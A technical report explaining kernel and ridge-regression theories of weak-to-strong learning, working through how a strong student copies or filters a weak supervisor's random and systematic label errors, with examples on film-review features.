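# Random and systematic supervisor errors in kernel theories of weak-to-strong learning

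## What is weak-to-strong learning, and how do kernels describe it?

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable machine-learning model on labels from a less capable source. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "favourable" for a film review. The source, which may be a smaller model or a person, is called the weak supervisor, and the model that learns from it is called the strong student. The supervisor gets some labels wrong, and the training data doesn't mark which ones. Even so, the student is often more accurate than the supervisor. Kernel theories explain this by treating the student as a kind of linear regression, which makes it possible to work out which patterns in the labels, right or wrong, the student will learn.

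Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed the setup at OpenAI as an analogy. Developers steer language models with human judgements of their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. But a model more capable than its overseers may write a million lines of intricate code, which nobody can reliably check. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the future system, so they could run the experiment now and grade it against known answers. They also warned that the analogy may fail in a way that is important here, because the errors of today's weak models may differ in type from the errors people will make.

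The procedure takes three training runs. In the first, the experimenter takes a small model pretrained on a large body of general text and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on examples with true labels to get the supervisor. The supervisor then labels new inputs, and in the second run the experimenter fine-tunes a large pretrained model on those labels to get the student. In the third, the experimenter fine-tunes another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy's performance is the strong ceiling, the best one could hope for from the student.

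Two numbers summarise the outcome. The weak-to-strong gain is the supervisor's test error minus the student's. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling on 80%. The gain is 12 percentage points and the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. With a ceiling of 90%, the same gain would give a PGR of 0.4. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

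Across 22 language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. They recovered only about 10% in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Researchers still use the same measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. A team of AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' most effective method gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

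Those methods add steps such as filtering or reweighting the labels. Kernel theories mostly address the plain version, in which the student trains on whatever labels the supervisor produced. This is also the version in which it is hardest to explain why a student would outperform its supervisor. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student that fits the weak labels on unlimited data should imitate the supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. That conclusion holds for a student that can fit any function, but kernel theories start from a student that fits some functions far more easily than others.

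### Fine-tuning as regression on fixed features

A pretrained model turns each input into a representation, which is a long list of numbers called features. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats a fine-tuned model as a function that computes this representation, fixed by pretraining, followed by a linear function learned in fine-tuning. The linear function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Fine-tuning chooses the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared distance between predictions and labels plus a penalty of strength β on large weights.

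In an invented example, a model represents four film reviews using three features. Tone is a strong feature, length is a weaker one, and whether the word count is odd or even is a very weak one.

| Review | Tone | Length | Odd or even word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +0.1 |

The kernel is the four-by-four table of inner products between these rows. Each entry is the sum of the feature-by-feature products of two reviews. Reviews 1 and 2 give 4 − 1 − 0.01 = 2.99, and reviews 1 and 4 give −4 − 1 + 0.01 = −4.99. A large positive entry means the two reviews have similar representations, so a label on one pulls the prediction for the other in the same direction. The regression depends on the representation only through the kernel. If K is the kernel, n the number of training examples and y the column of labels, the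 student's predictions on its training inputs are K(K + nβI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of the kernel's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers across the four reviews that the kernel only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue. In this example, the eigenvectors are the columns of the table. If we divide the kernel by the number of reviews, the tone pattern (+, +, −, −) has eigenvalue 4, the length pattern (+, −, +, −) has 1, and the word-count pattern (+, −, −, +) has 0.01. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the labels along each eigenvector by λ/(λ + β), where λ is the eigenvalue. With β = 0.1, the factors are about 0.98 for tone, 0.91 for length and 0.09 for word count.

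So the student reproduces most of the variation in the labels if they vary with tone or length, but only about a tenth if they vary with word count. The representation does encode word count, but so faintly that the student would need a very large weight to use it, and the penalty discourages large weights. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect, because training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first.

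The large-eigenvalue directions, here tone and length, span the student's dominant subspace. The boundary of this subspace is partly a convention, since real eigenvalues decline without a clear break. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrepancies are Virtue* that they usually fall fast, so ridge regression works like a soft cut-off. A training sample of reasonable size also reflects the dominant directions faithfully, so what the student learns along them carries over to new inputs. Xue and colleagues build this property into their definition of the "principal" part of a representation. A large model also has many small-eigenvalue directions, which together can let it memorise its training labels exactly with little effect on its predictions elsewhere.

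A linear student also lets theorists track the supervisor's errors through training separately from the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, define a linear learner as one whose predictions are linear in the labels, so training on the sum of two sets of labels gives the sum of the predictions learned from each set alone. Since a supervisor's label is the truth plus an error, a linear student's predictions are the sum of what it would have learned from the truth and what it would have learned from the error. Ridge regression is linear in this sense, and so is gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early, provided the penalty and the stopping time don't depend on the labels.

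### The kernel regime

In practice, developers usually fine-tune more than a linear layer on top of the model. Changing the model's internal weights also changes its features, so the description above no longer strictly applies. To handle this case, theorists use the idea of a kernel regime, in which a network trains as if its features were fixed.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which a kernel can describe fine-tuning. The model's output must change about as much as a straight-line approximation in its weights would predict, and the gradient of the output (how strongly it responds to a small change in each weight) must stay roughly what it was before training. When both hold, the gradients serve as the features, one for every trainable weight, and the same analysis with kernels and eigenvectors applies.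 The resulting table of inner products is called the neural tangent kernel. Fine-tuning can be expected to meet these conditions because a pretrained model can often nearly do the task already. It then needs only a small adjustment, and a straight-line approximation is close when the adjustment is small enough.

Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in blanks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Of 14 tasks, 8 consistently showed kernel behaviour by a lenient criterion, which required the straight-line version of the model to achieve at least half of the improvement from real fine-tuning. The wording of the task also mattered a great deal. On some tasks, the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning when a sensible prompt turned the task into filling a blank, but trailed by up to 16 without such a prompt. On a question-sorting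 task whose prompt was only a colon, with 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 56% and fine-tuning scored 80%.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and measured how far the fine-tuned model's outputs drifted from those of its linear approximation. The distance generally grew as the penalty weakened. On a grammaticality test, it rose from 1.06 under the heaviest penalty to 1.47 with none. On a sentiment task, it doubled from 1.7 to 3.4 as the penalty weakened, but fell to 2.8 when the penalty was removed. Although the title refers to large language models, the main experiments again used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters.

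Weak-to-strong theorists have relied fairly heavily on this work. Dong and colleagues cite it to extend their analysis from a linear layer to fine-tuning in general. Xue and colleagues also cite it, but acknowledge that they had no fixed representation to analyse when they fine-tuned entire language models, so they used the pretrained model's internal activations instead. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, object that most of the theory covers only abstract frameworks or models with a linear trainable part, and they analyse a small network that learns its own features. With plenty of data, their student corrected the supervisor's labels early in training, but in their experiments it lost nearly all of that advantage when they trained it until it fitted every label.

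The kernel regime is therefore an assumption with decent support when a modest-sized model is fine-tuned briefly on a task it can already almost do. It is more of a working hypothesis for long training runs or for models of the size now in use.

### What kinds of error a supervisor makes

The supervisor's error on input x is e(x) = g(x) − f(x), where g(x) is the supervisor's label and f(x) is the true answer. Li and Cai put no conditions on this error, so it need not average to zero, and errors on different inputs may be closely related. This generality is useful because errors arise in quite different ways.

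A tired annotator labeling reviews sometimes hits the wrong key, but would probably label the same review correctly a second time. Such errors are called independent label noise because an error on one example doesn't depend on that example's content or on errors in other examples.

A supervisor trained on a small sample makes a different kind of error. Its fifty training reviews may happen to include several long ones with undeservedly high marks, so it learns to mark long reviews too high. Another fifty reviews would have produced a different tendency. Dong and colleagues analyse this part of the error, called estimation error here, as variance that comes from noise in the supervisor's own training labels and shrinks as the number of labels grows. Estimation error varies randomly from one training sample to another, but once training ends, the supervisor applies the same tendency to every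 review.

More data cannot fix a blind spot caused by a supervisor's features. For example, a supervisor whose features register only which words occur in a review cannot learn to recognise sarcasm that depends on word order. Dong and colleagues use the term "approximation error" for the error that remains when the supervisor makes the best possible use of its features.

A trained model that always reports its best guess adds no independent label noise, since it gives the same answer to the same input every time. Its errors consist of estimation error and blind spots. Burns and colleagues accordingly describe the errors in their weak labels as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Human supervisors make all three kinds of error.

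An error is systematic if it is a repeatable function of the input, so that similar inputs get similar mistakes. Whether an error is systematic depends on how the supervisor produces it, not on the student. Whether a student copies the error depends on how the error lines up with that student's dominant subspace. Suppose one supervisor marks up every long review and another marks up every review with an odd number of words. Both errors are systematic, but the student with the three features above would reproduce about nine tenths of the first and one tenth of the second. A student whose representation encoded word count more strongly would reproduce much more of the second.

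Burns and colleagues conflated the two properties when they worried about "systematic errors that are easy to learn", though they then introduced errors of varying difficulty to see which ones students imitate. Separating the properties gives four cases, shown here with examples for the same student.

| | Inside the student's dominant subspace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The part of an annotator's slips that happens to line up with tone or length in this batch | The rest of the slips, which follow no strong feature |
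| Systematic | Higher marks for every long review | Higher marks for every review with an odd number of words |

When a student learns from a single trained supervisor, the supervisor's estimation error belongs in the lower row, even if it arose by chance. An error's size does not determine its column. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the large part of the supervisors' error lies where the student can represent it.

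## Which part of a supervisor's error does the student copy?

Li and Cai's two cases, in which a supervisor error of 5 leads to a student error of either 3 or 6, follow from a short calculation with right angles. The calculation applies to the simplest kind of student, which reproduces the part of the labels that lies in its subspace and ignores the rest.

### Splitting the error in two

The calculation treats every function of the input as a vector. The inner product of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs, so the squared length ‖h‖² of a function h is the average of h(x)². The supervisor's mean squared error is then ‖e‖², where e is its error function. Two functions are perpendicular if their product averages to zero, as the product of tone and length does in the table of film reviews.

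A student with fixed features can express only a subspace of functions. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares picks the function in that subspace closest to the labels. This operation is a projection, P, which keeps the part of a function that lies in the subspace. Q = I − P keeps the remainder, which is perpendicular to the subspace.

The supervisor's labels are f + e, the truth plus an error, so the student learns Pf + Pe. The truth itself is Pf + Qf. Subtracting one from the other leaves Pe − Qf as the student's error function. Since Pe lies inside the subspace and Qf outside it, Pythagoras' theorem gives

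student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

The supervisor's error splits in the same way, into ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². The gain is the difference between the two:

gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

The first term of the student's error, ‖Pe‖², is the copied error, which the student reproduces in full. The filtered error, ‖Qe‖², disappears. The student's error also has a term that the supervisor's error lacks, ‖Qf‖², which comes from the part of the truth that the student's features can't express. Better labels don't reduce this term. It is also the error of the strong ceiling, because a student trained on true labels learns Pf.

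The student therefore does worse than its supervisor when the part of the true function it can't express is larger than the supervisor error it filters out. If the supervisor makes no errors, there is nothing to filter and the student can at best match it. The derivation doesn't depend on why the error arose, so the same projection applies to a trained supervisor's estimation error and its systematic errors.

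For example, let u and v be perpendicular functions of length 1, with u inside the student's subspace and v perpendicular to it. Suppose the true function lies in the subspace and the supervisor's error is e = 0.6u + 0.8v. The supervisor's squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The student copies 0.6u and drops 0.8v, so its squared error is 0.36. If the supervisor's error is 0.8u + 0.6v instead, its squared error is still 1, but the student's is 0.64.

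Because the supervisor's error is 1, these two numbers are also the copied shares. The strong ceiling has no error in this example, so the PGR, measured in squared error instead of accuracy, is one minus the copied share. The PGR is 0.64 for the first supervisor and 0.36 for the second.

In Li and Cai's example, the part of the truth that the student can't express has squared norm ‖Qf‖² = 2. The supervisors' squared error averages 4 along one direction and 1 along another, for a total of 5. If the larger part lies outside the subspace, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is 2 better than the supervisors'. If the larger part lies inside, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 worse. In general, ‖Qf‖² and the size of a supervisor's error determine only that the student's error is between ‖Qf‖² and ‖Qf‖² + ‖e‖², or between 2 and 7 in this example.

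Accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to choosing supervisors. Li and Cai simulated thousands of sets of ten supervisors and compared each supervisor's accuracy with its value to the student. When the errors pointed in random directions, the rank correlation was 0.70. It fell to 0.34 when the errors tended to lie mostly inside or mostly outside the student's subspace. Li and Cai constructed these errors and leave open how often real supervisors differ in this way.

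Averaging several supervisors' labels raises the same problem. Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 0.1 inside the subspace and 10 outside, while supervisor B has 1 inside and 0.1 outside, and their errors are perpendicular. The most accurate average of their labels gives B about 90% of the weight, and a student trained on it copies a squared error of 0.81. The best average for the student gives A about 91% of the weight and reduces the copied error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two copied errors can be arbitrarily large.

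### Misfit and gain

The idea that a student improves by the amount it fails to copy goes back to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), which defines the misfit as the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. For a student that projects, the misfit is ‖Q(f + e)‖², the squared norm of the part of the labels it leaves out. If the truth lies inside the subspace, Qf is zero, so the misfit equals ‖Qe‖², which is also the gain. In the example above, both are 0.64.

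Their first theorem lets the student choose from any convex set of functions, not only a subspace. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The supervisor's labels, the student and the truth form a triangle. If the truth is in the set and the student is the closest point in the set to the labels, the angle at the student is at least a right angle. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. For a subspace, the angle is exactly a right angle and the gain equals the misfit.

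The theorem assumes squared error, a convex set, unlimited data and a truth that the student can express exactly (realizability). It assumes nothing about the supervisor. A second theorem covers the case where the student's best function misses the truth by a squared error of ε and the student trains on only n labels. The guarantee is then weaker by two terms, one proportional to √ε and the other to 1/n^(1/4). Both terms fall slowly as ε falls and n grows. Halving the second takes 16 times as many labels.

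In experiments with small artificial networks, Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit matched almost exactly. They also trained a language-model-style network on molecules to predict properties such as solubility, using labels from eight much smaller networks. They subtracted each resulting student's misfit from its supervisor's error and chose the student with the lowest result. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this picked the best of the eight students. However, every student's true error was higher than this calculation gave, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of 1.07 to 1.24. The second theorem allows the gain to fall somewhat short of the misfit when the student cannot represent the truth exactly.

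Swapping the roles of student and supervisor shows that the student's gain depends heavily on realizability. When Charikar and colleagues made the better network the supervisor, the plots of gain against misfit were reversed, and the misfit now measured how much the student lost. This follows from the projection identity. With a nearly perfect supervisor, e is close to zero, so the misfit is about ‖Qf‖² and the gain is about −‖Qf‖². The student still disagrees with its supervisor, but the part of the labels it leaves out is correct. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when they gave both networks much less data for learning features. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, and after training on the smaller one's labels, it was less accurate than the smaller one.

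A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if the student could have expressed the true function. Anyone can compute the misfit from unlabelled inputs, but Li and Cai prove that these inputs are not, in general, enough to determine whether the gain is positive.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. They replaced squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This divergence obeys a version of Pythagoras' theorem, but its value depends on the order of its two arguments. The guarantee holds only if the student minimises the divergence with its own prediction as the first argument, the reverse of the usual order.

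Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem still requires realizability and a convex set. Ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set, because averaging the probabilities from two of them usually doesn't give a third classifier of the same kind. They therefore trained a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features, which adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and so is the gain the theorem guarantees.

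The researchers trained larger GPT-2 models on labels from the smallest one, with k = 100. The students had a lower test loss than the supervisor on all four language datasets, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. The researchers suspected that realizability failed, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they compared both models with the best true-label student instead of the truth, the gain and misfit were much closer.

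That check supports their diagnosis but provides little evidence about accuracy. In the squared-error version, grading against Pf makes gain equal to misfit by algebra alone, because it removes the term ‖Qf‖². That term still counts toward the student's error on the real task.

### Ridge regression as a soft filter

A projection passes all or none of each direction, while ridge regression passes the fraction a = λ/(λ + β) from the film-review example. Squared error scales with a², and the student loses a fraction (1 − a)² of the squared truth. The values below use the same penalty, β = 0.1.

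| Eigenvalue λ | Fraction of the labels passed | Squared error copied | Squared truth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.8% | 83% |

The first and last rows come close to a projection. If u has eigenvalue 1 and v has eigenvalue 0.01, the error 0.6u + 0.8v gives a copied error of 0.30, compared with 0.36 under projection. Swapping u and v gives 0.53, compared with 0.64 under projection. The middle row has no counterpart in a projection, because the student copies half of what the labels contain there, whether it is correct or not.

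The penalty β also affects which errors the student copies. With the same supervisor and features, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the fraction passed at λ = 0.01 from 0.09 to 0.91, so the student copies most of an error that it would have mostly filtered out at the higher penalty.

Soft filtering introduces an interaction between truth and error. Suppose that along one direction the truth has size f and the supervisor's error has size e. The student learns a(f + e), so it misses the truth by ae − (1 − a)f. Squaring this gives

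a²e² + (1 − a)²f² − 2a(1 − a)ef

The first two terms are the copied error and the truth lost to shrinkage. The last is a cross term, which lowers the student's error if the supervisor's error has the same sign as the truth and raises it if the signs differ. Li and Cai derive the general form for any linear student and show that the cross term vanishes for every truth and error only if the student is a projection. For ridge regression, omitting the cross term can reverse the predicted sign of the gain.

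In their example, the truth is 1 and the student halves every label. Trained on true labels, it predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. A supervisor that gives the label 2 has a squared error of 1, but its student predicts 1 and has no error. The supervisor's exaggeration cancels the student's shrinkage, so the student beats the strong ceiling. A supervisor that gives the label 0 is just as inaccurate, but its student also predicts 0 and has a squared error of 1. Under ridge regression, then, the effect of an error depends on its sign relative to the truth as well as its direction and size.

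The cancellation is easier in strong directions. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the supervisor needs to overstate the truth by only 10%, because 0.91 × 1.1 ≈ 1. At λ = 0.01, it would have to give labels 11 times the true value.

### Early stopping

Stopping training early filters labels in a similar way, even with no penalty. When gradient descent starts from zero, each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap to the labels along each direction, where η is the step size. After t steps, the student has learned 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the labels in that direction. With η = 0.1, after 100 steps it has learned more than 99.9% where λ = 1 but 9.5% where λ = 0.01. After 10,000 steps, it has copied the labels almost completely in both directions.

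In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) worked out how much a student can gain this way. Their networks have a random, fixed first layer, so only the output weights are trained. The supervisor learns from unlimited true labels and its only flaw is having too few features, so all of its error is what this report calls a blind spot. The student has infinitely many features and can express whatever the supervisor can. With unlimited training it reproduces the supervisor, so any gain has to come from stopping early.

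If the true pattern has length 1, the best possible student error is the square of the supervisor's error. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.1. Because its output is the projection of the true pattern onto its own few features, that output contains 90% of the true pattern plus some stray patterns with a squared size of 0.09. The missing tenth of the true pattern contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error, and the stray patterns contribute the other 0.09. If the student learns the true pattern faster than the stray ones and stops training before it learns the stray ones, it avoids most of the 0.09. It can't avoid the 0.01, because filtering the labels can't restore what the supervisor left out.

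Oliveira and Paquette show that a suitable stopping time achieves this rate when the truth has a single level of complexity and the supervisor is wide enough to learn most of it. Their proof treats the random features as Gaussian, an approximation that their simulations support. If the truth mixes simple and complex parts, the best stopping time may differ for each part, and the improvement can be smaller.

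### A student that corrects its supervisor's penalty

A student can also gain when all its features are equally strong. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied this case with a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression on the same features. The supervisor trains on noisy true labels. If its penalty is too small, it fits some of the noise, and its error is mostly estimation error. The student then trains on the supervisor's labels with its own penalty, which can supply the missing shrinkage.

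The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance multiplied by the number of features per training example. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25. Moniri and Hassani prove that such a student can't outperform a supervisor whose penalty is at or above this value. If the supervisor's penalty is lower, a student with more training inputs than features outperforms the supervisor with any penalty that is small enough. A student with fewer inputs than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and for some combinations of noise and sample size no penalty works.

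Li and Cai split this result into the terms of their own formula. In the two cases below, the supervisor's best penalty and the student's penalty are both 0.5.

| | Supervisor's penalty 0.1 | Supervisor's penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Copied error | 0.229 | 0.172 |
| Truth lost to the student's shrinkage | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| Added by the cross term | 0.062 | 0.232 |
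| Student's error | 0.498 | 0.611 |

The supervisor with the larger penalty is more accurate but produces the worse student. The student copies about 38% of the error in both cases because its features don't favour one direction over another. The two students differ because of the cross term. A heavy penalty shrinks the supervisor's labels toward zero, and the student then shrinks them further. This is the opposite of the case where the supervisor's exaggerated labels cancelled the student's shrinkage.

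A student whose penalty favours some directions can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. Moniri and Hassani gave the student a lighter penalty along one direction and varied how closely that direction matched the truth. When the match was close, the student beat a supervisor set to its best penalty of 0.25 for a range of student penalties, but it never did so when there was no match. The favoured direction represents the effect of pretraining. A student whose features already point towards the truth can shrink the other directions, which contain much of the supervisor's fitted noise, and lose little of the truth.

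## How do the two models' representations decide which mistakes survive?

The projection identity splits a supervisor's error into a copied part and a filtered part, but it takes the error as given. Xue and colleagues derive the error from the supervisor's representation, so their result depends on what the supervisor's features leave out and how much of that the student's features can express. Both models are again ridge regressions on fixed features, and they train on separate samples of inputs.

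### A dominant part and a remainder

Xue and colleagues assume that each representation splits into a dominant part and a remainder. In the dominant part, the features' variation and their correlation with the labels are about the same in the training sample as among all inputs. The remainder must vary very little in any single direction, and the remainders of two different inputs must be almost perpendicular or very small.

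The remainder can still have a large effect during training. Suppose that each of 1,000 film reviews has, besides tone and length, 100 million extremely weak features that consist of independent noise. Together these features add 50 to the squared length of a review's representation. The inner product of one review's remainder with itself is then 50, but with another review's remainder it is typically about 0.005, so the remainder identifies each review while adding almost no similarity between reviews.

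In the kernel divided by n, this remainder adds γ = 50/1,000 = 0.05 to each diagonal entry and almost nothing elsewhere. A ridge penalty β also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the effective penalty for predictions on new inputs is β + γ.

Some representations have no remainder, which can happen when the intrinsic dimension (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one) is small compared with the number of examples. For the three features in the original film-review table, it is 5.01/4, or about 1.25. A model can have more features than training examples and still have a low intrinsic dimension. The assumption also allows directions that are neither faithfully sampled nor fingerprint-like, only if they are small compared with the ridge penalty.

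### The theorem

For each model, let K be the kernel computed from the dominant part alone, on the n inputs that the student trains on. Xue and colleagues define

P_w = (K_w/n)(K_w/n + (β_w + γ_w)I)⁻¹

P_s = (K_s/n)(K_s/n + (β_s + γ_s)I)⁻¹

where w stands for the weak supervisor and s for the strong student. Each matrix is a soft projection. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it passes the fraction λ/(λ + β + γ) of a pattern of labels. P_w therefore passes the patterns that the supervisor can readily express, and P_s passes those that the student can.

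The theorem is about the prediction gap, the mean squared difference on new inputs between the student and the strong ceiling. If y is the column of true labels for the student's training inputs, then for large samples

prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y/√n‖²

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. P_w y is approximately the labels the supervisor gives. The supervisor trained on other inputs, but its dominant features behave similarly in both samples, so its labels are close to those it would have given had it trained on these. The remainder, (I − P_w)y, is the supervisor's error with the sign reversed. Its mean square, ‖(I − P_w)y/√n‖², is approximately the supervisor's test error.

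P_s then picks out the part of this error that the student learns. Because the student's predictions are linear in its labels, the prediction gap is the mean square of what the student would learn from the supervisor's error alone. The gap is therefore the copied error for a student with a soft filter. It has no cross term between truth and error because the ceiling shrinks the truth exactly as much as the student does.

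The student's own error depends on both the gap and the ceiling's error. Xue and colleagues prove that the student's error is the sum of the two if the effective penalty is small compared with the dominant eigenvalues and those eigenvalues are of similar size. Otherwise, they prove only an upper bound, which is the square of the sum of their square roots. With a gap of 0.16 and a ceiling error of 0.04, the sum is 0.20 and the bound is (0.4 + 0.2)² = 0.36.

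If both models have the same dominant subspace and act as exact projections, P_s(I − P_w) is zero. The student then reaches its ceiling, which is no better than the supervisor. The student can improve on the supervisor only if its dominant subspace represents the truth better than the supervisor's does, without representing too much of the supervisor's errors.

Estimation error is small in the theorem's setting. If the supervisor's training sample faithfully reflects its dominant features, a different sample would have produced nearly the same supervisor. Almost all the error in the formula therefore comes from the supervisor's blind spots or from its penalty shrinking its answers. These errors are systematic, and under the formula the student can filter out some of them.

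Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, derive the same quantity for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. They prove that if the student can represent part of the target that the supervisor's features miss, it falls short of its best possible performance even with unlimited labels. The extra error is the squared size of that part, halved because they define error as half the mean square. However, their guarantee that a student will beat its supervisor assumes that the supervisor's features miss none of the target, so the student gains only by filtering out estimation error.

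### A supervisor that confuses tone with length

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small example, restated here in terms of film reviews. Here y is how favourable a review is and ζ is its length, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The supervisor's single dominant feature mixes them as √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where η is between 0 and 1. The student's single dominant feature is y itself. Both models also have a large remainder of noise.

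With η = 0.6, the supervisor does best by multiplying its feature by √0.6, which gives the label 0.6y + 0.49ζ. The supervisor can't remove the length term without losing the information about y. Its error is −0.4y + 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The student's dominant subspace contains y but not ζ, so the student copies the −0.4y part of the supervisor's error and filters out the 0.49ζ part. It predicts 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. For example, the supervisor labels a review with y = 1 as 1.09 if it is long (ζ = 1) and 0.11 if it is short (ζ = −1), while the student predicts 0.6 for both. The student would have almost no error if trained on true labels, so the PGR in squared error is 0.6 and the copied share is 0.4. For other values of η, the supervisor's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)². Oliveira and Paquette found the same squaring for early stopping.

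The filtered part of this error is systematic, since the supervisor raises the scores of long reviews by a fixed rule. The student still drops it because none of the student's dominant features varies with review length.

The copied part of the error only shrinks the student's answer from y to 0.6y. This doesn't matter if the task is to decide whether a review is favourable or unfavourable, because only the sign of the prediction counts. The supervisor gets the sign wrong for about 22% of reviews, while the student is 100% accurate despite copying 40% of the supervisor's squared error. The shrinkage would cause mistakes if the task depended on the size of the score, for instance if a website recommended only films that scored above 0.8.

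### A student that also represents length

The example depends on the stronger model having no usable feature for something the weaker model responds to. This report's own variant, which isn't in Xue and colleagues' paper, adds length as one of the stronger model's dominant features, with the same strength as y.

The supervisor is unchanged, and the student differs only in having an additional feature. The supervisor's label, 0.6y + 0.49ζ, now lies entirely inside the student's dominant subspace, so the student reproduces it exactly. The student therefore has the supervisor's full error of 0.40 and gets the sign wrong for the same 22% of reviews.

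In intermediate cases, the outcome depends on how strongly the student represents length compared with its effective penalty. The table below uses an effective penalty of 0.01 and an eigenvalue of 1 for y.

| Eigenvalue of length in the student | Squared length error copied | Student's squared error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.17 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.22 | 12% |
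| 0.1 | 83% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.40 | 22% |

In the fourth row, length is only a tenth as strong as y by this measure, yet the student copies most of the length error. To avoid copying such an error, the student must represent the distraction weakly compared with the penalty, as well as more weakly than the truth.

If trained on true labels, all five students would learn to ignore length and would predict y almost perfectly. A developer who compared them on correctly labelled data would therefore find almost no difference, although one of them filters out 60% of this supervisor's squared error and another filters out almost none. A student that is more capable, in the sense that it represents more properties of its inputs, does not necessarily filter out more of the supervisor's error.

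The theorem also provides a way to compare pairs of models without true labels, because P_w and P_s depend only on the inputs. Replacing y with the worst possible labels of the same overall size gives an upper bound on the prediction gap, equal to the mean squared label times the square of the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) stretches any pattern. In the original example, this bound is 0.40, the same as the supervisor's error, so it doesn't guarantee any gain. A tighter bound that also accounts for the ceiling's error gives exactly 0.16. For the student that represents length as strongly as y, both bounds rise to 1, although the true gap is 0.40. The measure ranks the two students correctly but can greatly overstate the copied error, because it allows for labels much less favourable than the real ones. Xue and colleagues use it to predict how well real students, including a 7-billion-parameter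 language model, perform.

### Benign overfitting

So far, a student has filtered an error by failing to fit it. A model can also fit even the wrong training labels and still predict well on new inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting, a term that predates weak-to-strong learning. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) uses it for a linear regression that fits noisy labels exactly and still performs about as well as the best possible one.

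The fingerprint-like remainder makes this possible. For the 1,000 reviews with γ = 0.05, let the ridge penalty β be 0.001. If the labels contain a pattern outside the student's dominant subspace, the student reproduces γ/(γ + β), or 98%, of that pattern on its training inputs by attaching a separate correction to each review's fingerprint. A new review's fingerprint hardly overlaps with the others, so all 1,000 corrections together change its prediction by only a few thousandths.

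By contrast, when the student learns a pattern inside its dominant subspace, it also reproduces it on new inputs, whether or not it is correct. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1, the student reproduces more than 99% of a pattern on the training inputs and 95% on new ones.

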